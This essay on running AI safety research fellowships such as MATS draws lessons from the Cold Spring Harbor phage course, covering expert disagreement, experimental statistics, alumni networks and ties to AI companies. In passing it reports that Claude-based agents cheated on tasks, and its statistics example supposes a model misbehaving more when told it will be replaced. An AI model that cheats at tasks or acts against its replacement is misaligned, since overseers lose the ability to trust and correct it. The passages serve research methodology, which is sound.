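The study began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the program's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their differences and revised their scores.

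Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other two researchers, whom the researcher had not consulted. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
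| All | 53% | 49% |

Before talking, the experts agreed barely more often than chance. Talking didn't help overall, and it seems to have helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterward. The 68 percent comes from 65 comparisons, so its uncertainty is about 6 points even if all the comparisons were independent.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. Each pair's label is that one researcher's preference.

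The estimate of how well another expert would do came from scores taken at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, leaving out ties. It showed 77 percent agreement over 85 pairs. That figure covers only pairs in which somebody had already seen a large difference, so it is not the general rate at which alignment researchers agree. For ordinary pairs, the figure is 53 percent.

Models did worse, scoring from about 41 to 60 percent. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so even the best model, Claude Fable 5, was at the edge of that range. It got 48 percent when it reasoned briefly and 60 percent at its highest effort setting. Some models' estimates changed by as much as 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question, which the experts had been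 told not to focus on. A fellowship that wants a second opinion on a proposal therefore still needs to get it from a person.

Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
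| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The first two rows make up 44 percent and are to be expected in a field without a paradigm. But misreading, ignorance of earlier work and unclear writing account for another 32 percent, and researchers could reduce those without settling anything about the future of AI.

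The study probably understates how much experts agree. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The schedule confirms that figure, with 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. Some researchers were also judging work outside their specialty.

It also tested a different kind of judgment from the one the phage course taught. Choosing between two plans means guessing what will matter, and Delbrück's own guesses were often bad. His students learned to judge finished experiments. Nobody has run the equivalent test on alignment researchers. That test would involve showing several mentors the same finished result with a known flaw and seeing whether they all find it.

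### A minimum rule for experiments

A fellow runs a model 100 times with ordinary instructions, and it misbehaves in 12 runs. When the instructions mention that the developers plan to replace the model, it misbehaves in 20 of 100 runs. The fellow wants to report that the threat of replacement makes the model misbehave more.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is a common one. Chance alone would make the two counts differ somewhat even if the threat had no effect. To see by how much, pool the two conditions, which gives 32 misbehaviors in 200 runs, or *p* = 0.16. With *n* runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is:

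√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.052

The observed difference is 0.08, or about 1.5 standard errors. If the threat made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in eight. The difference falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors, so the experiment does not yet show an effect. It doesn't rule one out either, since the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point decrease to an 18-point increase.

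The obvious remedy is more runs. If the true rates are 12 and 20 percent, the fellow needs about 330 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of passing the two-error mark. At $20 a run, a plausible price for a long task with an AI agent, those 660 runs would cost $13,200. Baig and colleagues mention that projects in Anthropic's program assume a computing budget of $15,000 a month, so this comparison would use most of a month's budget. A fellow with less money could still report the first result, but only as a hint.

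The fellow could also fool themselves in ways the calculation doesn't account for. Suppose they tried five unrelated changes to the instructions, each with its own control runs, and reported only the most striking result. If none of the changes had a real effect, the chance of seeing at least one gap this large would still be about 48 percent. The 100 runs might also be ten tasks repeated ten times each. Runs of the same task tend to come out alike, and if the correlation between them is 0.3, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The difference would then be only 0.8 standard errors.

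A short rule would cover these cases. Fellows would decide on the number of runs before looking at the results. They would report that number, the uncertainty, every condition tried, and how many of the runs used different tasks. They would not claim an effect for a difference smaller than two standard errors. Every stream that runs experiments on models could adopt this rule, and a fellow from one stream could then check a draft from another in half an hour.

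### One standard or several

Streams have good reasons to keep their own standards. A mathematical proof has no error bars, and a legal analysis is only as good as its interpretation of the law. Even in experimental work, someone studying how a single neural network does arithmetic may learn more from finding one clear mechanism than from a thousand runs. Requiring large samples from everyone would favor questions with easy, repeatable measurements and strengthen the pull toward easy problems that Wentworth complains about.

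A community that trusts only its favorite kind of evidence may overlook the rest, as the phage group's response to Avery shows. This is a risk in an unsettled field, where nobody knows which kind of evidence will be decisive. Delbrück himself proposed a "principle of limited sloppiness" to explain how important ideas emerge from experiments without rigorous controls. If an experiment is only meant to suggest an idea, a fellow who spends three weeks tightening it has probably wasted most of that time.

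But none of this is a reason to treat 12 and 20 out of 100 as different. Researchers need to know whether the gap could be luck, and the arithmetic is the same whether they expect AI systems to deceive their developers or think that fear is overblown. Avery's case doesn't count against holding everyone to this standard, because Delbrück and Luria didn't reject his results on statistical grounds.

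The phage course could use a narrow standard because its subject was narrow. A program as varied as MATS would do better with a low minimum standard for all experimental work, plus further requirements that each stream writes down for itself. If fellows know that one stream accepts a single worked-out mechanism and another requires results from five models, they can plan for either, rather than guessing from a mentor's mood and planning around that mentor.

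### Signs that a standard is missing

An organizer can look for these signs without being an expert in every stream:

- Two mentors who read the same result separately name different flaws as the most serious, and neither thinks much of the other's choice.
- Fellows ask who will review a draft before they decide what to put in it.
- People at talks say they don't believe a result but can't describe an experiment that would change their minds.
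- Posters show bars of different heights with no number of runs, and nobody asks for it.
- No fellow in a whole cohort withdraws a claim after criticism from someone outside their stream.

The first of these is the easiest to test. The organizer could give six mentors the same four-page report, ask each for its most serious flaw, and count how many name the same one. If four mentors name the same flaw and the other two each name a flaw no one else named, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of mentors agree. Repeating this with a new report for each cohort would show whether agreement was rising, which the average mentor rating can't show.

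## Keeping the cohort together afterwards

After three weeks, the phage students went back to jobs in different cities and countries. Those who kept up with phage research often met again at Cold Spring Harbor, where they worked, taught and reported results alongside people from other years. Hayes likens these summer visits to a pilgrimage. MATS has many more alumni, and they study more varied subjects, so it is less obvious what would bring them back together.

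### Staying on and coming back

Several students in the 1947 class stayed after the course to do virus research, and the laboratory gave them space in the building where they had taken it (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). By 1951 a newcomer could spend most of the summer there. The phage course ended on July 14, the course in bacterial genetics ran from July 18 to August 6, and the annual phage meeting opened on August 20. Of the 15 people whom the Long Island Biological Association names in the genetics class, seven also took the phage course. Adams and Delbrück lectured in both courses, so those seven spent six weeks, half the length of a MATS winter cohort, with each other and some of the same senior researchers.

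In an oral history, the biologist Gordon Lark (2015) recalled that Szilard and Novick, who had both taken the phage course in 1947, decided that he should take it too. He needed money for the tuition, so he wrote to Demerec to ask for work. Demerec had none to offer but passed the letter to Adams, who hired Lark as his technician for the summer of 1949. They agreed that Lark would take the course before starting the job.

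Lark was by far the youngest student, and Adams paired him with Joe Bertani, which Lark remembered as an act of great kindness. Lark's work with Adams on phage T5 that summer led to his first publication, in 1950, and Adams became his thesis supervisor (University of Utah Oral History Project, 2015).

Other people returned in new roles. Nancy Collins of New York University assisted with the course in 1947, and Nancy Bruce, evidently the same person under a married name, studied a distant relative of phage T1 there in 1951. George Streisinger spent the summer of 1947 at Cold Spring Harbor studying how fruit flies choose mates. By 1951 he was Luria's student and had returned to cross phages. Working near the phage researchers may have drawn some people to the field as effectively as the lessons did.

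### What people shared at the phage meetings

Delbrück held the first three phage meetings in Nashville and moved them to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950, by which time attendance had grown from eight to about 35. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, the meetings continued there every year through 1981.

The 1951 meeting lasted three days. Many of the results were new, and some people sent theirs with a colleague. Kozloff passed on Watson and Maaløe's finding that phosphorus from a parent phage ends up in every part of the offspring that contains phosphorus, and Frank Putnam passed on work by Maaløe and Stent.

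Delbrück and Niccolò Visconti brought a theory they had worked out at the laboratory that July and August. They proposed that phages inside a bacterium multiply and then mate repeatedly with random partners. If phages mated only once, each offspring could have at most two parents, but experimenters had found offspring with traits from three. Repeated mating explains this, because the offspring of two phages can mate with a third. The theory also gave other researchers something to measure, the average number of rounds of mating in a cell.

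Some of the reports were less finished. Guy Barry had looked for separate structures on the surface of bacteria where different phages attach, and had found no evidence of them. Adams discussed his criteria for classifying viruses, which colleagues could criticize before he presented them to strangers at an upcoming conference in New York.

At least three of the 14 presenters had taken the phage course: Adams in 1946, Bertani in 1949 and Barry in 1950. Nobody from the 1951 class presented, but the meeting came only five weeks after their course. Barry's example suggests that a new student could report results to the group a year later.

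Watson, by then the director, wrote in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1969* (1969) that fewer than 100 people had attended the phage meeting until a few years earlier. Attendees now filled the 280-seat lecture hall, even though the laboratory had divided the meeting by type of phage and extended it to a week. Watson had thought of molecular biologists as a small group "containing most of our best friends", but realized almost suddenly that there were probably more than 2,500.

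### How stable the phage group was

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) used the phage group to study how a new branch of science forms. He distinguished four kinds of tie between scientists: discussing current research, writing papers together, one training the other, and working in the same laboratory. He then described four stages of growth, which differ in how these ties are arranged.

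| Stage | How people are connected | Phage research |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | People take a similar approach to a problem but may not be in contact | Scattered researchers before the phage group formed |
| Network | Pairs and threesomes work together, and the partners change often | Delbrück, Luria, Hershey and their early recruits |
| Cluster | Researchers and students gather in a few places and see themselves as a group | Summers at Cold Spring Harbor, and Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech |
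| Specialty | Institutions train and hire people for the field, and many members don't know each other | Molecular biology as Watson described it in 1969 |

The phage group, more than 40 percent of whom were physicists, was less stable than its reputation suggests. Turnover was high and most of the earliest members did not stay, but the group kept recruiting people and forming new partnerships. At any given time, the network consisted mostly of pairs and threesomes, with few, if any, larger groups.

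Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, doubts that Mullins's stages explain much, because historians named the phage group and decided who belonged to it only afterwards. He also objects that Mullins relied mainly on secondary sources and paid little attention to the science. The definition of membership affects the turnover figures, because a historian who counts anyone who published even one phage paper will find more people leaving than one who counts only regulars. The finding about pairs and threesomes should depend less on that definition, and it fits how pairs such as Szilard and Novick, or Watson and Maaløe, worked.

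According to Mullins, leadership, supporting institutions, a substantial problem and luck all help a network become a cluster. He and Belver Griffith also argued in *Science* in 1972 that small, socially coherent groups can produce major changes within a discipline. Both arguments rest on groups that became well known, so they can't show how often a coherent group achieves nothing.

The phage group depended heavily on Delbrück. In 1949 his wife was expecting a child and they stayed in California. According to Hayes, many of the group, including Watson, joined him in Pasadena for seminars several times a week instead of returning to Cold Spring Harbor. But the course still ran without him that year, and Lark and Bertani met there.

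The ties also survived the loss of a leader. Adams died in October 1956, at 44, leaving a textbook with about a quarter of its chapters unwritten and some of the others years out of date. Hershey took charge of the editing, found that one person couldn't do it in a reasonable time, and asked for volunteers. Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959) names 14 people who revised chapters, four who wrote the missing chapters, and Nancy Collins Bruce and Rollin Hotchkiss, who edited the appendix on methods.

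In the preface, Delbrück estimated that about 100 people were doing basic phage research. The 14 revisers included Benzer and Stent from the class of 1948, Bertani from 1949 and Franklin Stahl from 1952. They had different employers, and no program required them to help. Their help is better evidence of a peer network than the affectionate stories, because they spent time on work for which a dead colleague would get most of the credit.

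### Why a larger cohort is harder to connect

In a group of *n* people, the number of possible pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A class of 16 people has 120 possible pairs, and a cohort of 120 has 7,140. People can keep up with a limited number of colleagues, so suppose each member stays in touch with 15 others in the group.

| Group | Possible pairs | Share connected |
|---|---|---|
| Phage class of 16 | 120 | 100% |
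| Phage meeting of 35 | 595 | 44% |
| MATS cohort of 120 | 7,140 | 13% |
| Full lecture hall of 280 | 39,060 | 5% |

Everyone in the class of 16 knows everyone else, while each fellow in the cohort of 120 knows 15 of the 119 others, about one in eight. Growth alone could leave MATS with a less connected network, even if it ran the same program as well as before.

A thin network can still be useful if fellows can introduce each other. Suppose that the 15 ties are spread at random among the 120 fellows, and consider two people who don't know each other. Each has 15 contacts among the remaining 118. The chance that they have at least one contact in common is:

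1 − C(103, 15) / C(118, 15) ≈ 0.89

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. A fellow who needs a stranger's help could therefore get an introduction through one person almost nine times in ten. But if each fellow still has 15 ties and they all lead to others in a closed circle of 16, no introduction can reach anyone outside that circle.

Fifteen ties per fellow may also be too many to expect. MATS reports that the median survey respondent from its summer 2023 cohort met six potential collaborators during the program. If fellows in a cohort of 120 keep only six ties each, about 5 percent of the pairs are connected, and two fellows who don't know each other have only a 27 percent chance of sharing a contact. Organizers of a cohort this large should therefore pay attention to how many people each fellow gets to know and whether those people all come from the same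 circle.

### What MATS alumni kept

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, the last of which was in summer 2023, and 46 percent responded. Of those 72 people, 63 percent had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54 percent had met a mentor or adviser. Fifteen percent had made none of the kinds of connection the survey listed. People who had kept in touch may have been more likely to respond.

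The respondents valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. Eighty-two percent called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. This fits the phage course, in which students learned from partners as well as from instructors. But these figures don't measure how many ties lasted after the program.

The written comments give better evidence on this point. One person said that researchers they had met at MATS later asked them to comment on drafts. Another said they had been talking continuously with their mentor for almost two years. A third said their MATS contacts were the main people they relied on in person in their daily research. Exchanges like these make up a peer network, though a few selected comments can't show how common they are.

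Forty-six percent of respondents said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, although they had already been through a program meant to provide them. Perhaps their old contacts had moved to other subjects, or their own new projects needed different skills. The need may be greatest for people who work alone, as 29 percent did. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections from MATS had made a real difference.

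A shared office connected some alumni with other researchers, as summers at Cold Spring Harbor had done. One said that MATS had led to membership of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several organizations and independent researchers, and that this had brought many more connections, including friends in other organizations who passed on information. Those friends may not have been in the same cohort or attended MATS at all.

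MATS's extensions can also connect cohorts. A fellow from the autumn 2026 cohort who starts a six-month extension when the cohort ends on December 4 would still be there for the whole winter cohort and the first few days of the summer one. A twelve-month extension would cover the entire summer cohort too. An experienced fellow working near the new arrivals could show them how to use the computing systems and tell them which experiments had already failed. If extending fellows go home and continue remotely, the extension gives them time for research but does little for the next cohort.

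Some alumni have organized their own meetings. One respondent had organized two conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how models learn, and said they probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. These conferences are the closest parallel in the survey to Delbrück's phage meetings.

Others have founded organizations. A respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS. An organization lets a few fellows from a cohort work together every day, and it can hire later fellows. But its members may need the rest of their cohort less, since they now have colleagues at work.

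### Stream, office or cohort

MATS lists 62 streams for winter 2027. If that cohort has about 120 fellows, the average stream will have only two. Two fellows and a mentor would make a trio of the kind Mullins found in the phage group, but a trio is too small to be a community. The people who valued their peers so highly in the 2024 survey may have been in larger streams, because the second round, in summer 2022, had only six mentors.

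Whether fellows stay attached to their stream or to the wider cohort depends partly on how one counts. In a hypothetical cohort of 60 streams with two fellows each, MATS asks all the fellows a year later whom they have exchanged unpublished work with in the past three months. It finds 300 pairs, of whom 45 shared a stream. That means 75 percent of stream partners are still in contact, compared with less than 4 percent of all other pairs, so stream partners are about 20 times as likely to stay in touch. But 85 percent of the lasting ties are between people from different streams, and an organizer who supported only the streams would neglect them.

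The same survey could test whether sharing an office mattered. If 80 fellows worked in Berkeley and 40 in London, 55 percent of all possible pairs would be in the same city, so about 55 percent of lasting ties should be too if the office had no effect. A figure of 85 percent would be strong evidence that people had mostly stayed in touch with those they saw every day.

Joint papers are easier to count than conversations. It would be better to count only projects that two or more alumni began after the program ended, since most papers that come directly out of a fellowship were started under its mentors. MATS could compare pairs of alumni from the same cohort with pairs from different cohorts who worked on the same subject. If both kinds of pair wrote papers together equally often, shared interests would be enough to explain the collaborations, and the cohort itself would have added little.

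Until someone collects figures like these, the office seems the most likely unit for most fellows. It is larger than a stream, people in it meet without arranging to, and it can include members of earlier cohorts. The whole cohort matters too, but mostly because people choose a few colleagues from it. The stream may matter more than the office or the cohort for a fellow whose stream has ten people and its own software.

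### What an organizer can do

With three cohorts a year of about 120 people each, MATS would have more than 1,000 new alumni in three years. A reunion for all of them would be a large conference, where people would mostly talk to those they already knew. Watson faced the same problem in 1969 and responded with more meetings on narrower subjects. That summer the laboratory held a three-day meeting on tumor viruses and another on the lactose operon, a set of bacterial genes that work together.

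An organizer could start with a yearly meeting of about 35 alumni from several cohorts who work on one subject, such as detecting deception in models. Everyone would bring unpublished work, which could include a failed experiment. People who couldn't come could send results with a colleague, as Watson and Maaløe did. Alumni at AI companies may not be free to discuss all their work, but they could still criticize other people's.

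Small meetings exclude people. Watson admitted that the laboratory deliberately under-advertised its main symposium so that it wouldn't have to turn away 300 to 400 people a year. It mostly invited speakers and the scientists they recommended, along with a few people who kept asking. This favors people who already have friends in the field. One MATS alum said the program had left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and a meeting that invites people by recommendation would probably never reach that person. Reserving a quarter of the places for alumni who apply without a recommendation would help and would do little harm to the discussion.

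Former fellows could also return as teachers. If a program opened with the shared exercise described earlier, in which everyone reproduces one known result, ten alumni could each lead a group of twelve fellows, each from a different stream. Every fellow would then know eleven people outside their stream before the projects began, and the groups would connect 660 of the cohort's 7,140 pairs of fellows. The alumni would meet the new cohort and each other. They would need pay or leave from their jobs, and the exercise would suit only the fellows who run experiments.

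A fixed place is the most expensive of these measures. Watson thought Cold Spring Harbor worked partly because it was quiet and had few diversions besides lectures, conversation, sailing and the library. He believed this encouraged friendships and eased the competition between laboratories working on the same problem. A shortage of beds was the main limit on expansion, and Delbrück's wife, Manny, was among the first to give money for new dormitories. MATS already has offices in Berkeley and London, so it could begin more cheaply by keeping ten desks in each for visiting alumni and paying for a month's housing at a time. It probably needs a fixed place more than the phage group did, because it has about 100 mentors and nobody in Delbrück's position.

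Alumni may eventually help to run the institution that hosts a course. Philip Morrison, who took the phage course in 1947, was a sustaining member of the Long Island Biological Association four years later. In 1969, twelve participating institutions had representatives on the board of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and together gave the laboratory $42,000 for improvements. Norton Zinder, who had taken the phage course in 1949, represented Rockefeller University. Maurice Fox represented MIT and Samson Gross represented Duke, and the 1951 class list includes an M. S. Fox and an S. R. Gross.

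## Handling jobs, access and secrecy around AI companies

In 1969 Zinder, Fox and Gross all worked at universities, whereas many alignment researchers now work for the companies whose models they study. Those companies also supply mentors to the fellowships and choose which outsiders may examine an unreleased model. A fellowship organizer has to decide how far to rely on the companies for money, jobs and access.

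### What phage students paid and where they worked

The Long Island Biological Association's accounts list $120 in tuition from the six phage students of 1945 and $450 from the fifteen students of 1947. If everyone paid the same, each student paid $20 in 1945 and $30 in 1947 (a little over $400 in today's money). In the year to April 1952, the laboratory took in $2,179 in tuition, apparently for the phage and bacterial genetics courses together, and spent $833 on summer courses. The fees covered the direct costs, though probably not the instructors' time.

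Some students couldn't afford the fees. In 1951 seven people shared $500 from the John D. Jones Scholarship, and four of them, including Fox, were in the phage class. Lark (2015) recalled that a job with Adams let him take the course at eighteen, and that the job included washing dishes for the course.

The class lists give each student's institution. The 1951 column includes three auditors.

| Institution at enrollment | 1945 | 1947 | 1951 |
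|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Research institute, public laboratory or foundation fellowship | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Military | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Commercial company | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the places students came from, and some students may have gone into industry later. Zinder, Fox and Gross didn't, but students who kept in touch with the laboratory were probably more likely than the others to be academics.

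The laboratory had trouble competing for scientists. In 1947 it received a US Public Health Service grant to revive its research on how X-rays change chemicals in solution. Demerec tried to hire a team, but good biochemists were in such demand that the laboratory couldn't offer them enough to come, so he postponed the project.

### What fellows earn

MATS fellows' pay has risen quickly. The figures below come from its calls for applications for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027. MATS counts a month as four weeks, so the summer figures are a third of the twelve-week totals.

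| MATS cohort | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027 | $6,400 | Up to $8,000, or up to $16,000 in technical streams |

A winter fellow receives a stipend of $19,200 over twelve weeks. The computing budget can add $24,000, or $48,000 in a technical stream. According to Baig and colleagues, Anthropic's Fellows Program has planned its projects around $15,000 of computing a month. An independent program can therefore match a company in computing budget.

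Stipends for a cohort of 120 in the fellowship program come to about $2.3 million. If everyone used their full computing budget, that would add $2.9 million at the lower limit or $5.8 million at the higher one. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the program, in 2021, was $195,000.

Fellows who win an extension receive $7,680 a month for another six or twelve months, or about $92,000 for a full year. To get one, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and MATS accepts about 80 percent of those who apply. A mentor who works at an AI company therefore has a large say in whether the fellow has an income next year. Even with a considerate mentor, the fellow may hesitate to propose a project that would embarrass the mentor's employer.

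### How many alumni join AI companies

MATS's headline figure, that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, doesn't separate company employees from everyone else. Its survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gives a "frontier lab" percentage for each cohort, ranging from 50 to 100, but these percentages are too unreliable to quote as the share of alumni who join AI companies. The results also give 83 to 100 percent for "AI safety org", so most people would have to be in both categories. The written summary contradicts that range, putting work at safety organizations as low as 50 percent in some cohorts. Each cohort had between 4 and 20 respondents, who were probably more successful than the alumni who didn't reply.

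The same survey is more useful on how MATS helps people get hired. Thirty-two respondents said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference from someone at Anthropic or OpenAI is likely to count most at those companies. The companies don't need to recruit aggressively to attract fellows, because their employees already know the fellows' work.

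Even a reliable percentage would need interpreting, as an older survey shows. *MATS alumni impact analysis* covers people who finished before the winter of 2023–24. Three of them chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", which is work that makes AI systems more powerful. One was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was supporting startups meant to improve safety. An earlier version of the analysis had counted five people in this category, but two of them belonged to a later cohort.

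Seventy-two alumni answered that survey, so three is about 4 percent. The figure could be 4 percent or 1 percent, depending on how one classifies the second and third jobs. MATS could avoid the problem by asking alumni separately for their employer, their team's main task and their best other offer.

### The dispute over company jobs

People who favor company jobs point out that a company's staff choose how to train a model, which tests it has to pass and whether to release it. They argue that a researcher who knows how to detect deception can influence those choices more as a colleague than by publishing a paper the training team may never read. The phage course worked partly this way, when scientists such as Mudd took its methods home to their own laboratories. Companies also have models, training records and logs that outsiders can't access.

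A fellow who joins a company may still help researchers outside it by mentoring. Neel Nanda leads a MATS stream while working at Google DeepMind, and researchers at Anthropic have jointly supervised projects. The fellowships would be much smaller if every mentor had to work for a nonprofit.

Critics worry that employers will steer the research. This can happen without an improper order, as a case from Cold Spring Harbor shows. Albert Kelner, a bacteriologist on the laboratory's staff, took the phage course in 1947. That year he was also looking for mutant microbes that made more antibiotics, on a project funded by the company Schenley Laboratories. He irradiated the spores of actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, and counted the mutants. The share of mutants kept rising with the dose of ultraviolet light, but with X-rays it leveled off at about 20 percent at 200,000 roentgens.

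According to the Long Island Biological Association, nobody had seen this plateau in a large number of similar studies. Kelner thought of three explanations: actinomycetes might differ from other microbes, earlier researchers might have used doses too low to reach it, or something unknown might have distorted his curves. He didn't find out which was right, because this part of the work was "subservient to the larger problem" of antibiotic production.

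Demerec wrote in the same volume that the laboratory had full freedom to pursue its funded research, within the programs it had proposed. This is consistent with Kelner's case, because he stopped when his results led away from the antibiotics research Schenley had paid for. An alignment researcher at an AI company may drop a puzzling result for the same reason if it has no bearing on the next model. Wentworth's argument about selection also applies, since a company has good reasons to keep people who make visible progress on its current problems.

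A second worry is that companies will drain the independent groups. The biochemists of 1947 show that a research grant doesn't help if the researchers can do better elsewhere. The loss depends on who would otherwise have filled each job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company and a nonprofit both want the same fellow. The fellow would get 20 percent more done than the company's second choice. The nonprofit has no second choice and would leave the post empty for six months. Over two years, the company gains the equivalent of 4.8 months of work by hiring the fellow, and the nonprofit loses six. The fellow should then join the company only if a month of work there is worth at least 25 percent more than a month at the nonprofit. A fellow with two offers can ask both employers what they would do if turned down.

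The third worry is that safety researchers help companies build more powerful AI sooner. The two alumni who work on pretraining are the clearest examples, but safety research can also have this effect. Alignment researchers did much to develop training on human ratings, which ARENA teaches, and the method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Defenders reply that a model that follows its users' intentions is both safer and more useful, so it would be odd to avoid every method with commercial value.

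It seems reasonable to judge the job rather than the employer. A post testing unreleased models gives a fellow access that no outside group can offer. A post in pretraining mostly gives the company another capable engineer, and a fellowship that exists to reduce risk shouldn't count it as a success without evidence that the person is changing how the company trains its models. A fellow could also found an outside group, such as Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, which tests AI systems without having to build them.

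### Secret and military work at Cold Spring Harbor

Phage researchers shared unpublished results with each other at Cold Spring Harbor, but the laboratory had also taken on secret work. From about November 1942 until February 1945, a group from Columbia University's war research division developed anti-submarine equipment there, having chosen the site for its low electrical and magnetic interference. The group's space included the Davenport Laboratory, where the first phage course met five months after the group left.

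In January 1945 the laboratory's board decided to ask the group for an account of its work. The group's director replied on July 31, while Delbrück's class was in session. He thanked the laboratory warmly and regretted that he couldn't yet give a full account.

The laboratory's staff worked for the Chemical Warfare Service from September 1942. They studied aerosols, mists fine enough to reach deep into the lungs, as a treatment for people injured by poison gas or germs. They found a way to measure the droplets directly and helped set the army's standards for a plastic nebulizer. They also designed a nozzle that could fill a small room with germ-killing mist in seconds, and at least one secret and two top-secret installations asked for it. Harold Abramson, the army doctor who had run the program, wrote in the Long Island Biological Association's report for 1945 that he knew only part of what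 the installations did with it.

Apart from War Department reports, Abramson knew of only one publication from the war work, a short note on giving patients penicillin as a mist. Other doctors could improve on the treatment, which was in wide use within two years. But secrecy kept the designers of the nozzle from fully learning how well it worked, which was a drawback even for people who accepted the reasons for secrecy.

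War research also brought in nearly half of the laboratory's income in 1945, providing $12,987, including a foundation's contribution, out of total receipts of $27,984. The staff finished the work in September 1946, according to the Long Island Biological Association, and the contract ended that December.

In his report for 1947, Demerec accepted that secrecy had had its place in the war but called it "entirely out of place" in basic science. He argued that scientists should be free to choose a problem, work on it, discuss their progress and publish. He objected to secrecy by companies as well as governments. That summer, two Russians and a Portuguese scientist had missed the laboratory's symposium because their governments wouldn't let them travel, although the laboratory had offered to pay. One paper arrived from each country, and the laboratory published both.

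Military funding soon returned. In the year to April 1952, the army paid the laboratory $24,719 for research and the Atomic Energy Commission paid $32,107. Together these made up 77 percent of its special research grants and contracts. The Long Island Biological Association's secretary wrote that this research was basic science, but that the staff would be ready to adapt it in a national emergency.

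The army's share came from Camp Detrick in Maryland, its center for biological warfare research, and supported Vernon Bryson's work on bacterial mutation. Time's *Germs for World War III?* reports that for 22 months during the war, a team at Camp Detrick that included bacteriologists and geneticists secretly looked for the best way to spread disease from the air. Theodor Rosebury, who led the project, later returned to Columbia University and published the results as a book.

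Bryson published his findings openly in the laboratory's annual report. He was also one of five regular instructors in the 1951 bacterial genetics course, whose students included Emily Kelly of Camp Detrick. Her colleague Werner Braun lectured to the class and spent part of the summer at the laboratory, where he began testing whether the mutations a manganese salt causes in bacteria are linked to changes in the cells' metabolism. Neither of them was in the phage course, whose only military student that year was Marilyn Bozeman of the Army Medical School. But seven people took both courses and so spent three weeks in the same class as a Camp Detrick scientist.

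Phage researchers needed open experiments to discuss their work openly, but they clearly didn't need a laboratory free of military money or secret projects. Anyone who doubted a result about T4 could get T4 and repeat the experiment. When fellows base their main result on a company's internal model, their listeners can't repeat the work, however freely the fellows talk about it.

### What fellows may use and publish

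MATS describes its stipends as private grants from a nonprofit to individuals doing independent research. A fellow with a mentor at OpenAI therefore doesn't become an OpenAI employee, and would presumably need a separate agreement to use an internal model. The MATS list of frequently asked questions covers taxes, visas and remote work in some detail, but not confidentiality, publication review or access to models. Since terms may differ between streams, applicants should get answers to a few questions in writing before they accept a place:

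- Who can delay or block a paper, for how long and for what reasons?
- Can the fellow show unfinished results to people in other streams?
- Who keeps the code and data if the mentor changes jobs?
- Will the project depend on a model that the company might withdraw?

The program's closing symposium encourages openness, since fellows can't easily present research they aren't free to describe. Fellows also need work to show their next employer, and one who spends twelve weeks on a result that has to stay inside a company may leave with a good reference from that company but no work anyone else can judge.

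A company can let fellows publish unflattering results, as Anthropic has done in its Fellows Program. Chen and colleagues reported that agents running on Claude cheated, and Baig and colleagues reported that Claude models scored poorly at judging proposals.

Readers can't tell from published papers what a company has held back. If a program starts 50 projects and publishes 40, the other ten may have been dull, unfinished or embarrassing. A program could help by listing every project at the start and later giving a one-line reason for each one that didn't lead to a paper. "Confidential" would be an acceptable reason, because readers could at least count how often it appeared.

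### What outsiders can check

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Anyone can download some models, but companies offer others only as a service that answers users' questions, and keep others for internal use only.

| What an outsider wants to know | Downloaded model | Model offered as a service | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it misbehave on a given task? | Can test | Can test | Cannot test |
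| What happens inside it as it answers? | Can record | Usually cannot | Cannot |
| Does further training change the behavior? | Can try | Only if the service allows it | Cannot |
| Does a published result hold up? | Can rerun on the same version | Can rerun until the company withdraws that version | Cannot |

A fellow can do a great deal of useful research without special access. Work on sycophancy or jailbreaks requires only a model's answers, which a hosted service provides. Most of what ARENA teaches about interpretability also requires the model's activations, so fellows have to use a model they can download.

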